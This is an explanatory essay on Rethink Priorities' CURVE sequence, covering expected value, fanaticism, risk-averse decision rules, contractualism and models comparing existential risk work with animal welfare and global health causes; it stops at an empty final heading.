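# Rethink Priorities' CURVE sequence on risk aversion and the priority of existential risk work

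## What was the CURVE sequence, and why did it question expected value?

"Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation", or CURVE, is a series of ten reports and essays that the research organisation Rethink Priorities published between 11 October and 7 November 2023. Rethink Priorities works within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. This requires comparing very different causes, such as preventing malaria, reducing the suffering of farmed animals, and lowering the risk that a pandemic or an advanced AI system wipes out humanity. Effective altruists call a risk of human extinction an existential risk, a term that also covers risks of other permanent losses of humanity's potential. Of these risks, CURVE deals mainly with extinction.

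Most of the contributors to the CURVE sequence belonged to Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, then only a few months old: Bob Fischer, Hayley Clatterbuck, Laura Duffy, Arvo Muñoz Morán, David Rhys Bernard and Derek Shiller. They set out to test two claims that are often made together, that altruists should set priorities by maximizing expected value and that anyone who does so will put existential risk ahead of every other cause. Fischer and Clatterbuck said in their introduction that they were not defending any particular division of resources for any donor or organisation.

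The three reports after the introduction cover alternatives to maximizing expected value. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Fischer and an anonymous co-author, considers contractualism, a moral theory that doesn't use expected value maximization. Clatterbuck examined how attitudes to risk affect the case for helping shrimp and insects, which may not be sentient, and Duffy extended the question to all the main causes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*. In the second part, the team assumed expected value maximization and asked whether existential risk work would then take priority. Duffy counted only the next few generations. Bernard examined the "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will later fall very low, and in another report estimated how quickly forecasts become less certain over longer time horizons. Muñoz Morán modelled the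 value of averting extinction under different assumptions about future risk and growth. The last two posts are a model for comparing the cost-effectiveness of causes and an essay by the organisation's co-chief executives on how they intended to make their own decisions.

### How large numbers take over the sum

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Duffy's example, option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. A's expected value is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives saved and B's is 0.01 × 1,200 = 12, so someone who maximizes expected value picks B, even though B has a 99% chance of saving nobody and A would almost certainly save 10 people. Duffy then raises the number of people B could save to 1.2 trillion and cuts the chance of saving them to 1 in 100 billion. B's expected value is still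 12, so someone who maximizes expected value still picks it.

In an expected value calculation, a large enough payoff makes up for any nonzero probability, however small. Fischer and Clatterbuck point to two cases where this matters in practice. Insects and shrimp vastly outnumber people, so even a low probability that they are sentient can give projects to help them a higher expected value than projects to help people. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". Future people also vastly outnumber present people. Suppose, for illustration, that ten quadrillion people will live if humanity survives this century. An action that cuts the probability of extinction by one in a trillion is then worth 10,000 lives in expectation, and few donors could save that many for certain.

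The same reasoning applies to a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for a wallet today. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet is the better bet at any probability above zero that the stranger is honest. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. They call the general attitude behind it fanaticism, which means preferring any chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, to a certain modest one. Fischer and Clatterbuck suggest that spending everything on shrimp or on existential risk may already be fanatical, though they add that one can reject fanaticism and still want to spend heavily on both.

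### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Most people initially think fanaticism must be wrong, and Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a vivid example of why. A donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain, or to fund speculative physics research with, say, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. By expected value, the research is the better choice. Wilkinson finds this as counterintuitive as everyone else does, but he accepts it because the alternatives look worse to him. He also distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

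*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents the simplest argument on his side as a story. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man's ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. To avoid this ending, a theory must either permit refusing some swap however large the gain, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or accept that every ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

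One way to be timid is to cap how much value can count. The worth of adding more then depends on how much there is already, so a choice between two charities today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational, and in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends the argument against two critics. Beckstead and Thomas agree that timidity is implausible, but they don't endorse the alternative either, and they leave the paradox unresolved. They show that a theory that accepts the devil's last ticket also ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite one.

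### Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero

One compromise is to ignore very unlikely outcomes and maximize expected value over the rest. The classic test is the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on), so the total is infinite, and someone who maximizes expected value should pay any price to play. Someone who ignores outcomes with probabilities below 1 in 10³⁰ would value the game at $99.

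Clatterbuck took up this proposal in July 2024 in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, which sets out four objections. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, and it would be odd for the principles of rational choice to change at one particular probability. Rounding also leaves people unable to choose sensibly between two options that both fall below the cut-off. The most serious objection is that it can make people ignore things that matter. If an asteroid were on course to end all life, a billion people might each be able to launch, at moderate cost, a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. Together the missiles would have about a 63% chance of success, but nobody would launch one if everyone ignored chances below 1 in 100 million.

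Clatterbuck defends ignoring small probabilities that reflect ignorance. She leaves open whether anyone should ignore small chances that they actually know, such as the odds of a long run of tails. A ruler with only centimetre marks cannot reliably distinguish a board 10.4 cm wide from one of 10.6 cm, and evidence about muggers with magical powers is far less precise than that. Suppose that keeping the wallet leaves a chance of meeting a second mugger who offers twice as much. The right choice depends on whether that chance is more or less than half the chance that the first mugger is honest, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell. Clatterbuck argues that people may treat the probability as zero in such cases because they have no better guide to action.

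She acknowledges that the hardest case is a missile whose chance of stopping the asteroid lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, with nobody knowing where. Rounding to zero seems reckless, because firing in vain would only waste a missile, while wrongly holding back would lose the world. She answers that when one error is so much worse than the other, people should act on one of the higher figures. That gives the right verdict about the asteroid, but it also lets the size of the stakes decide when to round, and rounding was meant to stop the stakes from deciding everything. Her conclusions about existential risk are modest. Donors should be wary of a high expected value that comes from long shots they know almost nothing about, and if they count the small chance that a project averts an AI catastrophe, they should also count the small chance that it hastens one.

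### The contractualist alternative

Rounding down only drops some terms from the sum, whereas contractualists object to the adding itself. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if the agent cannot justify it to others, meaning that someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Each person may object only on their own behalf. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a transmitter room during the World Cup final, and the only way to free him is to cut the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would each lose a little, but they cannot combine their losses into one large complaint. No single viewer's loss comes close to Jones's, so the right thing is to free him.

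To apply this to charity, Fischer and his co-author measure the strength of a person's claim to help mainly by how much the help would raise expected value *for that person*. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can eliminate either Amy's risk or the risk to the 200. Rescuing the 200 saves two lives in expectation and rescuing Amy saves half a life, but the contractualist probably rescues Amy because her claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's. A donor who reasons this way wants each dollar to do as much as possible to meet people's claims, adjusted for strength.

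The Against Malaria Foundation, the AMF of the title, pays for bednets, and a net modestly reduces the risk of death for someone in a malarial region. Existential risk work offers each living person much less. Fischer and his co-author take one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, as a common guess at how much such work might reduce the risk. Future people have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them is extremely unlikely to exist, and contractualism gives no weight to how many of them there could be. Fischer and his co-author concede that existential risk work wins even for a contractualist if AI is likely enough to kill people who are alive now and donors can do enough about it. They doubt that most people hold such views. But many who fund AI safety expect the danger within their own lifetimes, so the argument does little to settle what they should fund.

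Critics objected that contractualism does not add up benefits across people. One commenter imagined Mary, who is almost certain to die of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars on a cure. The same money would buy some 330 million bednets and could save tens or even hundreds of thousands of lives. But nobody can say in advance whose lives, and each person under a net gains only a fraction of a percentage point in their chance of survival, so Mary's claim is stronger than any of theirs. If that is right, contractualism does not even favor giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series from an economics blog, repeats the example and finds the verdict close to the opposite of what effective altruism stands for. Suikkanen's introduction to contractualism lists its treatment of groups of different sizes among the standard objections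 to the theory, along with its treatment of animals.

Fischer replied that a claim is weaker when it costs more to meet, so Mary's claim to a billion dollars is weaker than her claim to a hundred. He also endorsed a suggestion from another commenter, Michael St Jules, that a contractualist could add up small risks of death across people and weigh the total against a certain death, while still refusing to add up lost minutes of football. This preserves the case for bednets but somewhat weakens the larger argument, because the small reductions in risk that existential risk work gives the eight billion people now alive would also add up. One basis point each comes to 800,000 lives. Finally, Fischer said that the problem is bad but no worse than the problems of other moral theories, and that he was defending only a claim about what follows if contractualism is true. He thought that anyone who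 gives contractualism some credence should probably not put all their money into existential risk work.

Even that depends on how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. The reviewer favours weighting the value each theory assigns to an option by the theory's probability and adding up the results. A theory with astronomical stakes then outweighs the others. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty this way and gives *any* credence to a reckless theory must act recklessly. Fischer told another commenter that the series offered no theory of moral uncertainty.

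### The objection from the axioms

The reader who later wrote that review raised the first objection to the whole project in the comments on the introduction, asking why odd results should count against a rule with such strong foundations. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if maximizing the expected value of something. People are also bad at thinking about large numbers, and the rival rules have odd results of their own. The reader noted that risk aversion sometimes means choosing an option when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Fischer replied that the team mainly wanted to explore what the alternatives imply, and was content to motivate them without arguing for them at length. That fairly describes the first three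 reports, so someone already convinced of risk-neutral expected value will find little in them to change their mind.

St Jules correctly argued that the objection overstated what the theorem shows. The conditions require maximizing the expected value of *some* utility function, but that function need not increase in proportion to the number of lives. A function that levels off, such as his suggestion of the arctangent of total welfare, meets all the conditions and ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as a utilitarian would, but prevents a tiny chance of a vast payoff from outweighing everything else. It is a timid theory in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, so what we should do can again depend on how the ancient Egyptians fared. Fischer answered that the team had concentrated on rounding down instead, partly because a ceiling on utility seemed to conflict with theories of value, and partly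 because people probably round down anyway.

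## Does aversion to risk count for or against existential risk work?

Most people would rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100. Economists explain this by saying each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Most altruists, however, think the thousandth person saved matters as much as the first. Someone who agrees but still prefers a 99% chance of saving 10 people to a 1% chance of saving 1,200 must be averse to risk itself.

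Duffy distinguishes three forms of risk aversion. Aversion to the worst outcomes means giving extra weight to the worst states the world could end up in, whoever causes them. Difference-making risk aversion means giving extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. Ambiguity aversion means rating options lower when their probabilities are poorly known. A risk-averse donor may therefore fund work against human extinction that is unlikely to succeed, because they dread extinction, or refuse to fund it, because they dread wasting the money.

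### Four rules for weighing risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a leading rule for the first attitude, risk-weighted expected utility (REU). Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, lists an option's outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement on the outcome before. In an ordinary expected value calculation, each improvement counts in proportion to the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first puts that probability through a weighting function, r:

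REU = Σᵢ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome, u(xᵢ) is its value, and u(x₀) is zero. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the result is the expected value. If r(p) = p², better outcomes get less weight than their probability, and worse ones get more. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that an outcome's weight therefore depends on both its own probability and the chance of getting something strictly better.

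Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* gives the example of a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Its expected value is $50, but with r(p) = p², its REU is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so a risk-averse person turns it down.

In Clatterbuck and Duffy's difference-making version of the rule, DMREU, the outcomes are the changes a donor causes, and doing nothing counts as zero. Duffy measures risk aversion by asking how high the chance of saving 1,000 people must be before a donor would give up saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor answers 1%, and Duffy treats 5% as moderate risk aversion. If r is a power of p, as in Buchak's example, an answer of 5% means that r(0.05) × 1,000 = 10, so r(p) is about p^1.54. A 99% chance of saving 10 people then scores 9.8, and a 1% chance of saving 1,200 scores only 1.0. Even slight risk aversion reverses the expected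 value ranking here, since any donor whose answer is above about 1.2% will choose the 99% chance of saving 10.

In Bottomley and Williamson's weighted linear utility (WLU), the weight depends on the size of an outcome, not its rank. Rethink Priorities later used a version of WLU in Donor Compass, a tool for donors. That version gives larger benefits less weight, gives harms a weight above 1, and divides the total by the average weight. Duffy applied WLU to the difference a donor makes because estimating the total value of the world seemed intractable.

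When Duffy applied DMREU and WLU to existential risk projects, a project got credit only for averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under the last rule, expected difference made (EDM), a project gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. Since nobody knows how much a project lowers it, Duffy combined a range of estimates and gave extra weight to the worst. Buchak describes a simple rule of this kind, α-maximin, which takes the lowest and highest expected values that the evidence allows and weights the highest by α and the lowest by 1 − α. An ambiguity-averse person uses an α below one half. For example, if a project's expected benefit could be anywhere from −100 to 500, it scores 50 when α is 0.25.

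Clatterbuck's report on animals shows how differently these attitudes can rank the same options. Suppose a donor can either raise the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 units each to zero, or raise the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 units each to 50. If shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient, helping them adds 100,000 units in expectation, against 40,000 for helping the people. Under REU with r(p) = p², helping the shrimp is worth 190,000, against 40,000 for the people. Applying the same weights to the difference made reverses the order, with 10,000 for the shrimp and 40,000 for the people. Ambiguity aversion favours either helping the people or doing more research on sentience. Helping chickens, which are numerous and probably sentient, ranks above helping either shrimp or people on expected value and under both REU and difference-making aversion. Clatterbuck concludes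 that people can decline to put shrimp first without claiming that a given amount of pain matters more in a human. She and Fischer returned to the problem in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (*Ethics*, 2024).

### Duffy's comparison of causes

Duffy compared causes under all four rules. Two of the projects were hypothetical ways to reduce existential risk, one risky and one conservative. The risky project has the higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy modelled two versions of each, with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years ("near-term") or 10,000 to 100,000 years ("long-term").

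The alternatives were campaigns to free hens from cages, stunning shrimp before slaughter, a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms, bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation, and lobbying for road safety laws, which had about a 24% chance of success. Duffy measured every option in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost. She estimated that $1,000 averts 19 DALYs through bednets and the equivalent of about 1,500 through the ammonia project. She stressed that many of the inputs were guesses.

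The scores below are powers of ten. A score of 3 means 1,000 risk-weighted units of benefit per $1,000, and −3 means 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between rules, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | REU, moderate | REU, higher ambiguity aversion | DMREU (5%) | WLU, moderate | EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | EDM, higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
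| Long-term risky | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −5.4 | 3.7 | −5.1 |
| Long-term conservative | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Near-term risky | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 | 1.7 | −3.1 |
| Hen campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Near-term conservative | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 0.77 |
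| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Road safety laws | 1.3 | – | – | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 0.89 |

These figures include Duffy's revision of 6 November 2023, which corrected an error that had lowered the estimate for stunning shrimp from 38 DALYs per $1,000 to about 30. The Rethink Priorities web page shows the older table, in whole numbers.

The two long-term projects have about 80 and 30 times the expected value of hen campaigns, and the two near-term ones have roughly the same expected value as hen campaigns. Under DMREU, all four existential risk projects are worse than doing nothing. Duffy found that even a donor who answered only 3% to the calibration question would reject them all. This is because the weighting function, r(p) = p^1.54, weights a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe at about 1/1,700 of its probability, and a one-in-a-million chance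 of causing one at about one and a half times its probability. A project can therefore score below zero even if it is far more likely to help than to backfire.

Hen campaigns still do well under risk aversion because Duffy puts the probability that hens are sentient at about 90%, and there is good evidence that the campaigns work. They count as net harmful only at the highest level of WLU risk aversion she tested. Difference-making risk aversion also matters within global health. Road safety lobbying is about as good as bednets on expected value, but it loses at least half its relative value at low to moderate levels of this aversion.

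The long-term conservative project scores −3.8 on DMREU but 4.4 on EDM with higher ambiguity aversion, where its score is about 40 times that of hen campaigns. The gap depends on whether lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as making a difference, or whether only averting one does. One reader called the second view, which DMREU takes, a non-starter because nobody could ever know that a project had averted a catastrophe. But DMREU only requires an estimate, made in advance, of the chance that the project will avert one.

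Clatterbuck later drew a distinction that better supports EDM. An existential risk project may lower the chance of catastrophe even if none was coming, whereas a project to help shrimp never had a chance of doing good if shrimp aren't sentient. Duffy suggests that the right view may lie in between and give credit for a contribution that averts a catastrophe only in combination with other people's work. Even when reductions in probability count, the long-term risky project falls to −5.1 at the higher level of ambiguity aversion. Donors who dislike ambiguity therefore have reason to ask how likely a project is to backfire before asking how much it might achieve.

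### Is extinction the worst outcome?

Clatterbuck argues that aversion to the worst outcomes favours existential risk work over bednets even more strongly than expected value does. Buchak's analysis supports this in a simple case, where the world will probably be worth 0 but has a small chance of a disaster worth −100 and a small chance of a triumph worth 100. One donation makes the ordinary outcome slightly better. Another, which Buchak calls existential insurance, cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A third, an existential lottery ticket, raises the chance of triumph by the same amount. Each donation adds one unit of expected value.

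Someone averse to the worst outcomes ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last. Only someone averse to ambiguity ranks the sure improvement first, and even they may prefer the insurance if they are also strongly averse to the worst outcomes.

In Duffy's table, however, the long-term risky project beats hen campaigns by a factor of 80 on expected value but only about 16 on REU, and the conservative project's lead falls from 30 to 6. Her model includes disasters other than extinction. She ranks eight states of the world, formed from three possible evils: hens are sentient and suffering immensely, shrimp are too, and a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. The first is probably true already, so hen campaigns reduce suffering in some of the states to which REU gives extra weight. St Jules noted that the list of evils is limited, and a longer one could change the results again.

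The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that REU can even count *against* preventing extinction, because a long future might be worse than none. In his model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of wonderful lives and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery. Preventing extinction raises both chances in the same proportion. Expected value favours prevention because the happy future is a hundred times more likely. But with r(p) = p^1.5, which is slightly less risk-averse than the 1.54 above, the happy future is weighted as if its chance were 1 in 32 million and the miserable one as if its chance were about 1 in 7 million. A donor who follows this rule would therefore fund a painless end to humanity rather than prevent extinction.

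Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not averse to risk. He says that when a choice could harm others, the chooser should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, just as a climber leading a roped party should turn back if some of the others wouldn't take the risk.

One critic replied that most people would think it insane to destroy the world over a 1 in 10 million risk of dystopia, and that this discredits REU. Pettigrew answered that expected value also has unintuitive results when applied to the distant future. His conclusion depends on the inputs. If art, knowledge and other goods besides pleasure made the happy future more than two and a half times as valuable, preventing extinction would again be the better choice with a risk weighting of p^1.5. A low enough chance of misery would have the same effect. Duffy's model has no future worse than extinction, so her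 REU scores cannot settle the question. Pettigrew's argument also gives no reason to neglect work that makes a miserable future less likely, and someone averse to the worst outcomes should favor such work.

### Should donors care about making a difference?

Hilary Greaves and colleagues argued in 2022 that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, because it can lead people to choose stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose that, without any gift, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Gift A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Gift B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 25. B stochastically dominates A, so it is better for the world. But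 a donor who applies r(p) = p² only to the difference made scores A at 10 and B at 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, and chooses A.

Backfire risks create a second problem. In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) imagines that an action and doing nothing each have a 50% chance of leading to a tornado, but in different circumstances. Although the overall prospects are identical, a donor averse to difference-making risk will prefer to do nothing, because they give more weight to the chance of causing a tornado than to the equal chance of preventing one. Almost any action has remote side effects of this kind, so this attitude could favour inaction in almost every case.

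This weakens Duffy's DMREU results as a case for bednets, since she counted only the direct effects of each project. Saving lives also changes how many animals people eat and how much land they use. St Jules has suggested that a donor worried about harm to animals might therefore find bednets riskier than helping shrimp.

St Jules offers several repairs, which have different implications for existential risk work. One is to give less than proportional weight to both large benefits and large harms, which makes options with a small chance of a large benefit less attractive. Another is to compare every option with every other, rather than comparing each with doing nothing. Under some versions of the second, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain, because choosing the single life would mean giving up the chance to save a million. These versions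 could favour existential risk work even more than expected value does.

Clatterbuck cautiously defended difference-making in July 2024. One practical argument is that donors know much more about what their gift will change than about the total value of the world, so focusing on that change might be a sensible way to do good overall. Her answer to whether this works is "not always, maybe not very often". She thinks a donor can avoid some dominated choices by checking whether a gift's effects depend on how well the world is going anyway, as they do in the coin example. She also thinks choosing malaria prevention over existential risk work is probably not dominated.

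Her other arguments support valuing difference-making in itself. People blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, which suggests that causing an outcome matters morally, not only raising its probability. Many people also think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than one with the same total happiness in the opposite order, so perhaps improvement has value of its own.

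A commenter objected with William MacAskill's example of someone who pushes a paramedic aside to save the patient themselves, though less competently. Clatterbuck called the objection very difficult and suggested that what matters is that *someone* makes a difference. This suggestion answers the paramedic case but also weakens the argument for safe bets, because a whole community can take more long shots than one donor and still expect to achieve something.

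### The value that nobody's gift affects

Work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests that even people who reject expected value may often have to follow it. Any gift is tiny compared with the value in the world that it won't affect, and nobody knows how large that background value is. A gift lifts the total past a given level only if the background falls short of that level by no more than the gift adds, so a small certain gain can make up only a small shortfall, while a long shot occasionally makes up a huge one. If the background is uncertain enough, the option with the higher expected value has the better chance of reaching *every* level, which means it stochastically dominates the safer one. Tarsney concludes that even opponents of fanaticism must probably put existential risk first when it has the highest expected value, but he calls the case borderline because other reasonable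 estimates would reverse the conclusion.

St Jules doubts that the argument applies, because it holds only if background value is statistically independent of the gift's value. Uncertainty about how moral value depends on brain size, for example, affects both. Buchak accepts Tarsney's result but notes that a donor concerned with one cause or place faces a less uncertain background, and that the combined donations of many people could be large enough to outweigh it.

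Clatterbuck sees a dilemma for anyone averse to risk. If they take background risk into account, they will act much like expected value maximizers, but if they ignore it, they may choose dominated options. She doesn't claim to have resolved this dilemma.

These kinds of risk aversion do not remove fanaticism either. With r(p) = p^1.54, a 1 in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people scores almost nothing, but the same chance of saving about 800 quadrillion people would score higher than a 99% chance of saving 10. The function shrinks small probabilities but never to zero, so a large enough payoff can still outweigh a safer option. St Jules points out that difference-making aversion can also be fanatical about harm, letting a tiny chance of a terrible side effect rule out any action. Donors who want to avoid both kinds of fanaticism still need a cap on value or a cut-off for small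 probabilities.

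## Does maximizing expected value put existential risk first?

Someone who rejects both risk aversion and any cut-off for small probabilities still has to work out which cause has the highest expected value. The usual case for existential risk work relies on people in the distant future, so Duffy asked how well the cause does without counting them.

### Counting only the next few generations

Duffy counted only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years and assumed that population and quality of life stay near today's levels. Extinction would then eliminate roughly 1.2 trillion years of life (8 billion people × 150 years). Lowering its probability by one basis point (1 in 10,000) would save about 120 million years in expectation. If that costs $1 billion, each $1,000 buys about 120 years of life, compared with 19 from bednets.

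Nobody knows by how many basis points $1 billion would reduce existential risk, so Duffy considered twelve hypothetical projects. They differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be harmful, and how large it is. The five she found most plausible cut the risk by 0.2 to 1.6 basis points per $1 billion in expectation. They avert between 13 and 200 DALYs per $1,000, so the worst does slightly less good per dollar than bednets and the best does about ten times as much. Four more optimistic projects do 20 to 44 times as much good as bednets. Duffy called the last three implausible because, if they succeeded, they would have to cut the risk by at least 50 basis points per $1 billion.

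Hen campaigns avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000, and the ammonia project for shrimp does slightly better, so both beat all nine projects that Duffy took seriously. This ranking depends on how much hens and shrimp can suffer. Duffy's main estimate is that a sentient hen has about 29% of a human's capacity for welfare. If the true figure is 1% to 4%, hen campaigns avert only 73 DALYs per $1,000, and seven of the nine projects beat them, the best by a factor of nearly twelve. Duffy treats differences of less than tenfold as too small to rely on.

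Existential risk work can therefore compete with other causes even without counting later generations. Its value is nearly proportional to the basis points of risk it removes per dollar, so anyone who thinks AI safety grants remove far more than 1.6 basis points per $1 billion will rank it much higher. But its supporters usually have to count later generations to show that it is thousands of times better than everything else.

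### Why a dangerous future is worth less

The philosophers Toby Ord and David Thorstad and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski developed a simple model of what those generations add. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

W = (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving this century secures v for the century itself and a future worth W, which together come to v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it gains

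f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth 1% of one century's value, v, whether the risk is 2% or 80% a century, because a higher risk leaves more to cut but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. If money instead buys a fixed number of percentage points, the work is less valuable when the risk is higher. A cut of one point gains 0.5v when the risk is 2% a century, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

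Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, derived this consequence under a range of assumptions. He argued that people who think the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value need to assume a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will later fall. If the risk falls to r′ after this century, survival is worth v/r′, and the gain becomes f × r × v/r′. With f = 1%, r = 20% and r′ = 0.1%, the gain is 2v, which is 200 times the 0.01v gained from the same cut when the risk stays at 20%.

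### Growth, persistence and later risk

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends this model to run in years, let the value of each year grow, and let an action reduce risk for any length of time. It combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth, giving 20 scenarios. The risk patterns are constant risk, a time of perils, a steady decline, and two "great filters", meaning two dangerous periods with a safe one after each. The growth patterns include cubic growth, which economists and philosophers have used to model expansion into space, and logistic growth, which is exponential growth that levels off at a cap.

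The table gives the value of cutting the yearly risk by one ten-thousandth of itself for 50 years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| Risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0047 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| Declining | 0.0050 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 2,030 |
| Two great filters | 0.073 | 7.4 | 1,470 | 441,000 | 69,900 |
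| Time of perils | 0.088 | 9.1 | 1,820 | 546,000 | 86,200 |

The value of an action depends most on how the value of the future is assumed to grow. In a time of perils, the same action is about six million times as valuable if that growth is cubic as it is if value stays constant. Adding a second great filter reduces the action's value by only about a fifth.

Persistence matters less, though Muñoz Morán stresses it. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands. Muñoz Morán suggests that effects are unlikely to last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else would probably have done something similar before long. Extending an action's effect from 5 years to 50 makes the action nearly ten times as valuable in every scenario. Extending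 it from 50 to 500 multiplies the value by only 2.3 in a time of perils with constant value, since most of the danger has passed by then. One reader proposed benign AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets as lasting ways to cut risk. Muñoz Morán agreed that either could have a big effect, but doubted that any single project would bring them much closer.

*Rethink's CURVE Sequence* concludes from this that only cubic and logistic growth give existential risk work astronomical value, which seems too strict. One year of the world as it was in 2023 contains about 6.8 billion years of healthy life. If the risk reduction in the table cost $1 billion, then with constant risk and constant value, $1,000 would buy about 32 healthy years, less than twice what bednets achieve. A time of perils raises this to about 600, still below Duffy's main figure for hen campaigns. Adding linear growth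 raises it to about 62,000. The $1 billion cost is only an illustration, but if the true cost is similar, a donor who is sure of a time of perils needs very little growth to put existential risk first.

Few people are sure of any one scenario, and a scenario they think very unlikely can still dominate the expected value. Suppose someone gives a time of perils with cubic growth a 1 in 10,000 chance and otherwise expects constant risk and value. The unlikely scenario contributes about 55 years to the total and the likely one about 0.005. Rethink Priorities inferred in its summary that a minuscule credence in one scenario won't overshadow the others, since the value is finite in all 20, but finite values can still differ by this much.

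The values are finite partly because Muñoz Morán never lets the risk fall to zero. After a time of perils, it stays at 1 in 10,000 a year. One reader objected that this leaves about a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of surviving another million years, which practically assumes that no advanced civilization can last. Muñoz Morán replied that the same figure means a 99% chance of surviving each century, which may look optimistic or pessimistic depending on one's prior views. Muñoz Morán also agreed that later versions should let the risk keep falling.

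The choice of long-run risk matters a great deal. The researcher Carl Shulman has guessed that it could be one in a million per century. Putting that figure into the formula for a time of perils raises the gain from 2v to 2,000v. A 1% credence that Shulman is right then contributes 20v, ten times as much as being certain that the risk falls to 0.1%. This is the best reply to the CURVE models from within expected value theory. A vast and safe future can dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it unlikely, and a 1% credence is far above the tiny probabilities that raise worries about fanaticism.

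### What would have to be true for the danger to pass

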